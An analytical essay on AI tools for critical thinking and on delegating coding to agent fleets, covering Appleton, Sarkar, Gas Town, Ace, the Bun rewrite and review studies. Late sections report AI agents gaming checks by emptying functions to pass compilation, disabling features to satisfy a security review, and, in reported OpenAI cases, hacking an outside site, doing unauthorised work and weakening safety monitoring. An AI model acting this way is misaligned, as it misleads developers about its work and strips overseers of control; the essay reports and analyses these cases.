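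Mike Caulfield, who researches how people judge information online, doubts that chatbots should have opinions. In a 2025 Atlantic essay that Bownds (2025) quotes, he argued that making chatbots less flattering would not fix the bigger problem, which is that opinionated chatbots are a poor use of AI. He preferred the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view of models as "cultural technologies", tools for drawing on what other people know. In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, he blames much of the trouble on people treating a model like a respected elder who gives advice, and asks readers to imagine an AI-driven spreadsheet instead. His objection applies to Daemons, whose characters have personalities and take sides. Branches is much closer to what he recommends, since it sets out possible causes and leaves the user to judge them.

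### Sarkar's provocations

Advait Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher in Cambridge, has gone further than Appleton in building and testing software of this kind. His slogan is that AI should "challenge, not obey". In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, a talk in Vienna, Sarkar (2025) demonstrated a prototype through a fictional character, Clara, who works for a bottled drinks company. Her colleagues want a proposal on sustainable packaging, based on a new industry report.

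Clara opens the report and sees a summary of each section, which she can refocus on what matters to her, such as consumers. She reads the most relevant parts in full. The software shows "provocations" beside the text, which are short critiques, alternatives and counterarguments written by a model. She takes notes and builds an outline by hand, and the software turns the outline into a draft. She then adjusts the draft, writes some passages herself and gets more provocations as she goes, all without a chat box.

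Sarkar credits Clara with writing the document herself, although a model wrote many of the sentences. She chose what to read and what to argue, which may be more important. But the tool passes the test Appleton borrowed from Krakauer only if Clara can reason better when she no longer has it, and a demonstration can't show that.

She dismisses one of the provocations as useful but unnecessary. Sarkar counts this as a success, because a person who understands the work well enough to reject a criticism with confidence has benefited from considering it. But a user who rejects a criticism without thinking makes the same click as one who has considered it. Sean Goedecke, who writes a blog about software, argues that the best way to flatter clever people is to disagree with them in a way they can easily rebut, which makes them feel rigorous, whereas a devastating critique only makes them resentful.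 If he is right, a provocation tool could get excellent ratings by raising weak objections, and its designers would have to measure users' reasoning to detect the problem.

### What people report and what researchers measure

Much of the alarm about AI and critical thinking comes from self-reports. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed knowledge workers. As Sarkar summarises it, they reported putting less effort into critical thinking when working with AI than when working by hand. The difference was larger among those with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) also found a strong negative correlation between using AI tools and critical thinking.

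Elsewhere on her site, Appleton cites the Microsoft survey as one of two studies pointing this way, and compares scepticism and careful analysis to "muscles that atrophy without regular exercise". Neither the survey nor the correlation can show that these skills atrophy. A worker who puts less effort into a routine email may be saving it for something harder, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more in the first place. To show that a skill had weakened, researchers would have to test the same people over time, without the tool.

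Experiments give firmer evidence, but on narrower questions. Sarkar cites a randomised study by Kreijkes and colleagues in which secondary-school pupils who worked only with a language model understood and remembered less of what they read. The study measured a loss in comprehension and memory, not in critical thinking.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) provides the best support for asking questions. It compared an AI system that explained why an argument did or didn't hold up with one that put its explanation as a question. People who got the questions were better at telling sound logic from unsound. Appleton would hope for this result, since the study measured how well people reasoned, not how thoughtful they felt. But participants could see the questions while they judged the arguments, so the result shows only that a questioning tool helps while it is present. Sarkar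 also points to experiments with "cognitive forcing", in which an interface makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. These reduced over-trust, which is valuable, but a person can reject bad advice more often without getting better at constructing an argument.

The evidence for provocations is weaker than Sarkar's talk suggests. He said such tools can "reverse the loss of creativity and enhance it instead". His notes cite a study by Drosos and colleagues (2025) of provocations in spreadsheet work. The median diversity of people's results rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. He cites a then-unpublished study for the claim that such tools help people remember what they read and write.

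In *Designing AI tools that support critical thinking*, Tan describes a version that needs no computer. First-year undergraduates filled in a paper worksheet that repeatedly required them to decide what mattered in their proposals, which Tan thinks models cannot do. The worksheet also marked out which other tasks a machine could help with. Tan reports that the students went from vague proposals to sharp arguments in two hours. But two hours of concentrated work would improve most vague proposals, so a fair test would compare these students with others given the same time and a blank sheet.

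### When the tool argues too well

A questioning tool could also change people's minds without improving their judgment. In the experiments that Tappin reviews, recent chatbots instructed to change people's minds on political topics had a consistently large effect compared with no persuasion. If a devil's advocate in the margin argues that well, a writer may give up a sound claim because the objection was eloquent. The writer would feel challenged and would report in a survey that they had thought hard. Expertise does not rule this out, since some of the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues dropped correct diagnoses after reading CORA's answers.

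The same doubt applies to the critical model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. It made people more willing to apologise by telling them they were wrong, without establishing whether they were. Their willingness to apologise shows agreement with the model, so it doesn't prove that AI that challenges its users improves their judgement.

The danger depends partly on the form of the tool. Tappin notes that most studies of AI persuasion use conversations of five to ten minutes, and that the models' advantage shrinks when the comparison is with a piece of persuasive text. A daemon that highlights one sentence and then fades has much less opportunity to persuade the writer than a companion that answers every reply. A tool that asks for a reason also gives the writer less to defer to than one that supplies a counterargument. In these respects, the 2023 sketches look safer than the challenging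 companions in Appleton's 2025 essay, especially if those companions turn out to be chatbots.

Researchers could find out which effect a tool has by planting some bad objections among the good ones. People who are merely being persuaded would accept both, while people whose judgement is improving should accept the good objections and reject the bad. They should still show that judgement a month later on a draft that no model has commented on.

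## How much work people should hand to AI agents

An agent can take hundreds of steps before the person who gave it a task sees any result. Appleton's first principle, "protect human agency", is about who makes the decisions along the way. In her 2023 talk on generative AI and the web, she described agents that receive one prompt, make every later decision themselves and report back at the end. She called this "the path to self-destruction". She said most AI safety researchers were very worried that people would hand complex tasks entirely to agents that "go off the rails".

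Appleton preferred systems with a human in the loop, where a person reviews or redirects the work as it happens. Feedback loops are short, the agent has limited power, and the person makes the decisions. For example, an agent booking a holiday would show a few flights and wait for an answer, and it would not have access to the credit card. Appleton admitted that such systems would be slower and less convenient, so designers might not choose them. She also said it wasn't clear how much agency was too much to hand over at any one moment.

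### Gas Town

At the start of 2026 Steve Yegge, a programmer known for provocative essays, released Gas Town, a system that runs dozens of coding agents at once. The user talks to one agent, the Mayor, which never writes code but splits the user's plans into tasks for worker agents called Polecats. Another agent, the Witness, prods workers that stall, and the Refinery merges the workers' finished changes. Yegge produced 75,000 lines of code in 17 days this way, and wrote, "I've never seen the code, and I never care to."

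Steve Yegge's case for not looking at code is mainly about speed. In O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, he compares a programmer who reads code to a Formula One driver who parks mid-race to look at the engine. "Code is a liquid," he says. "You spray it through hoses." He also draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that computation keeps beating systems built on structure that people engineered, and concludes that programmers should stop writing rules for things a model could work out. He expects everyone to have the equivalent of an executive's chief of staff, and he thinks success will then depend on taste.

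Appleton's January 2026 essay *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale* treats Yegge's Gas Town system as design fiction, an object made to provoke questions about the near future. She had only "lightly poked at it". She ran a handful of agents herself and paid close attention to the changes they made. Her main criticism is that Yegge added components as he went instead of designing the system, and friends who tried it told her that it suited only his brain. When agents write all the code, she argues, design and planning become the bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide what to build first and how it should feel to use, and she thinks agents can't do this because those decisions depend on human context, taste and preferences.

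Yegge agrees with much of this. He warned that Gas Town's users would have to do "a LOT of design and planning" to keep the agents busy. He and Appleton disagree about whether a person can exercise taste without seeing the code. People can judge a button or a colour scheme from the screen, but the screen doesn't show whether the program's structure will make later changes easy or nearly impossible.

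Gas Town did not last. In August 2026 Willison quoted Yegge's admission that he had only ever used Gas Town to build Gas Town. Yegge wrote that it had worked "brilliantly" up to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but that Opus 4.7 always found more to adjust in Gas Town and never got to real work. He had already announced a successor, Gas City, that spring. According to the summary of Yegge's *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (2026), Gas City would provide auditing and rollback for fleets of agents, which are ways of keeping control without reading the code.

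### How far to stand from the code

Appleton thought both sides of this argument "mistake a contextual judgement for a personality trait". She wrote that how closely people should work with the code depends on six things.

| What it depends on | Agents can have more freedom | People should stay closer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and language | Command-line tools, popular web frameworks | Visual design, languages that models handle badly |
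| Feedback loops | The agent can run tests or check its work in a browser | Success is hard to define |
| Stakes | Broken images on a personal blog | Drug doses, bank transfers |
| New or existing project | A fresh start that is easy to throw away | Old code with unwritten conventions |
| Collaborators | One person working alone | A team whose agents can disrupt each other's work |
| Experience | A senior developer who recognises familiar failures | A newcomer who doesn't |

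In January 2026 Appleton wanted to stay close to the code for most serious professional work, but she expected to step back "over the next year or two". She thought tests, safeguards and specialised checking agents would make that possible, and that this infrastructure mattered "far more" than better models. Some of her colleagues at GitHub Next already directed agents from their phones and rarely touched code.

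Appleton probably underestimated how much the choice of model matters. Gas Town broke down when Yegge changed the model. In October, Willison described a game developer who said Anthropic's Fable 5 had made his team's highly autonomous way of working possible, and that another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, wasn't quite good enough. These are two anecdotes, but in both, how much people could delegate depended on the model.

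### Ace and control by a team

By April 2026 Appleton was more worried about teams than about individuals. In *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment*, a talk at the AI Engineer conference in London, Appleton (2026) said that implementation was "rapidly becoming a solved problem" and that the hard question was whether to build something at all. When a feature took weeks to write, colleagues had time to comment on drafts and change its direction. Now an agent can finish a feature minutes after somebody logs a request, and the team first sees it as a pull request, a batch of finished changes waiting for review. If they object at that point, the work is wasted. Two people may also have set agents to build the same thing.

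Ace, a prototype from GitHub Next, puts colleagues and agents in the same chat, backed by a shared cloud computer. In Appleton's demonstration, a team plans a new time filter for a news reader. They tell the agent to build it only after one colleague has suggested a dropdown menu and another has edited the requirements. Anyone who joins can read every prompt so far and see how the work reached its current state. This record gives the team something like the inspectable steps Appleton wanted for readers of scientific evidence.

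Appleton argued that much of what a team needs to know exists only in people's heads, such as the budget, who has the final say, what users have complained about, and what the company built before. She said agents could "never discover this context on their own". But Ace's agents can read the chat, so they have access to whatever colleagues discuss there. Authority is a stronger reason for her principle, because an agent that has the budget figures still has no right to decide how to spend the money.

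Appleton offered no evidence that teams make better products with Ace. Planning together takes time, and a team can agree on a bad plan.

### Litt on understanding in order to participate

People can approve a plan without understanding what the agents then build. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the document-software company Notion, argues in *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) that these people will struggle to come up with the next plan. He accepts that agents are getting better at verifying their own work, so people have less and less reason to read code just to approve or reject it. His own reason for reading it is that people must "understand to participate". A project takes many rounds with an agent, and a person's ideas for the next round depend on how well they understand what already exists.

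Litt connects this to cognitive debt, a term the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey helped popularise. In a passage Willison quotes, Storey warns that even when agents write code that is easy to understand, the people involved "may have simply lost the plot".

Litt has an agent explain each code change, starting with what was there before and what the change is for. The explanation ends with a five-question quiz, and he won't send code to colleagues until he passes it. When Claude wrote a script to move his website to an unfamiliar framework, he couldn't judge whether the script was right. He had Claude build a control panel instead, where he carried out the move step by step and watched the old and new sites side by side.

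This argument for understanding will still hold as models improve, but the argument from checking may not. However, Litt reports no measurements. An agent also writes the explanation and the quiz, so passing shows that he understood the agent's account of the code, which may leave out something important. For now, he also reads the changes themselves. It is also unclear how deep the understanding has to go. A film director can shape the lighting without knowing how to wire a lamp, and a programmer may need to know how the parts of a system fit together but not every line.

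### Bun and the case for delegation

The most impressive example of delegation is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The work took one engineer 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has a reason to present the project favorably, but Anthropic's own coding tool has run on the new version since June.

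He began with a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors reported by Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Finally, they revised the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks, with no tests skipped or deleted.

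The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the step disappeared too. A human reviewer could easily have missed that. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

In January, Appleton named Rust as a language in which models still regularly failed. Four months later, agents had written roughly a million lines of Rust. Its strict compiler probably helped by immediately flagging many of the agents' mistakes, which suggests that good feedback can make up for a language's difficulty.

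Sumner did not work the way Yegge recommends, though. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and read a lot of the new code beside the old. At one stage, agents removed compiler errors by replacing the broken functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He couldn't have read everything, since a million lines would take one person about a working year at 500 lines an hour.

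The new program was also supposed to do the same things as the old one, so almost every design question was already settled. The Bun rewrite is therefore strong evidence that agents can build very quickly, but it hardly tests Appleton's claim that design becomes the bottleneck.

Research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bears more directly on that claim. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*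 (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, Appleton is right to leave open-ended decisions with people, though the gap in ability may close.

### Where the work piles up

Faster coding has put pressure on review as well as design. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment. They were not reviewing any faster,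 and the company kept pace by letting more pull requests skip human review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same strain among other developers. They report larger and more numerous pull requests, authors who take too little care over them, and tired reviewers who skim or skip them. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review of code in its instructions to agents.

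*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI projects. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from people who run fleets of agents now get a human review, down from about 50% in early 2024. But these people were already getting less review than others in 2024, before the agents were in use, when the usual rate was about 80%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Slow review could explain why releases rose less than coding activity, but not why downloads lagged behind releases. We would expect that lag from Appleton's warning about features nobody asked for, though users may also have no time for more software.

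### Whether a human reviewer still helps

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed fewer of the changes, but the share that developers later reversed did not rise. This is more useful evidence about today's tools than the 2024 meta-analysis in which people made a stronger AI's results worse, because those experiments predate current agents. The finding suggests that many of the dropped human reviews had caught little that an automated review would miss. But the company may have kept people on its riskiest changes, and reversals include only the mistakes that somebody notices. They may also leave out pointless features that work, since developers have little urgent reason to reverse them.

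People can still resist a model's mistakes if they have formed a view of their own. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI system's, and most of those who were right kept their answer when the system was wrong. Someone reviewing finished code usually hasn't formed a view beforehand, which is another reason to agree on a plan before the agents start.

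Some failures are obvious only to a person who knows what the work is for. The game developer whom Willison described had asked another model, GPT-6 Astra, to apply fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working because Astra had secured the insecure features by turning them off. Sumner's agents did much the same when they emptied functions so the code would compile. Neither problem requires reading every line to find, since anyone who tried the game would have noticed. In August, Willison wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

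### What happens to beginners

Appleton thinks experienced developers can work less closely with the code because they recognise trouble, but people who delegate from the start may never gain that experience. Shen and Tamkin tested part of this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

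Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts did much better on the quiz than those who had it write or fix all their code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The study shows that people learn less about a task when AI does it for them. It covered only one short session with a chat assistant, so it doesn't show that people who use AI this way become worse programmers over several years.

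Yegge expects mentoring to solve the problem. In the O'Reilly conversation, he says that product managers and salespeople who build things with AI are the new juniors, and that today's junior engineers are trained well enough to mentor them. This could work for one generation, because those engineers learned by reading and writing code. If the people they mentor never look at code, those people will have less to teach the next group.

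### Agents that don't ask

Some AI agents have already misbehaved in the way Appleton worries about. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, discusses an interview about OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and about swarms of agents doing unauthorised work inside OpenAI. The interviewer, Ezra Klein, pointed out that the agents had posted hundreds of thousands of messages to each other without ever checking in with a human. In October 2026 OpenAI described further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These reports don't show how common this behaviour is, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

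A human in the loop offers little protection if the agent decides when to involve the human. Limits on an agent's power are more reliable when other software enforces them, for example by blocking a deletion until a person approves it. Such limits also don't require anyone to read a million lines. They do have the drawback Appleton conceded in 2023, because the agent has to wait while the person is asleep or in a meeting. Someone who receives a hundred requests a day will also start approving them without reading them, so designers should reserve approval for actions that are dangerous or impossible to undo.
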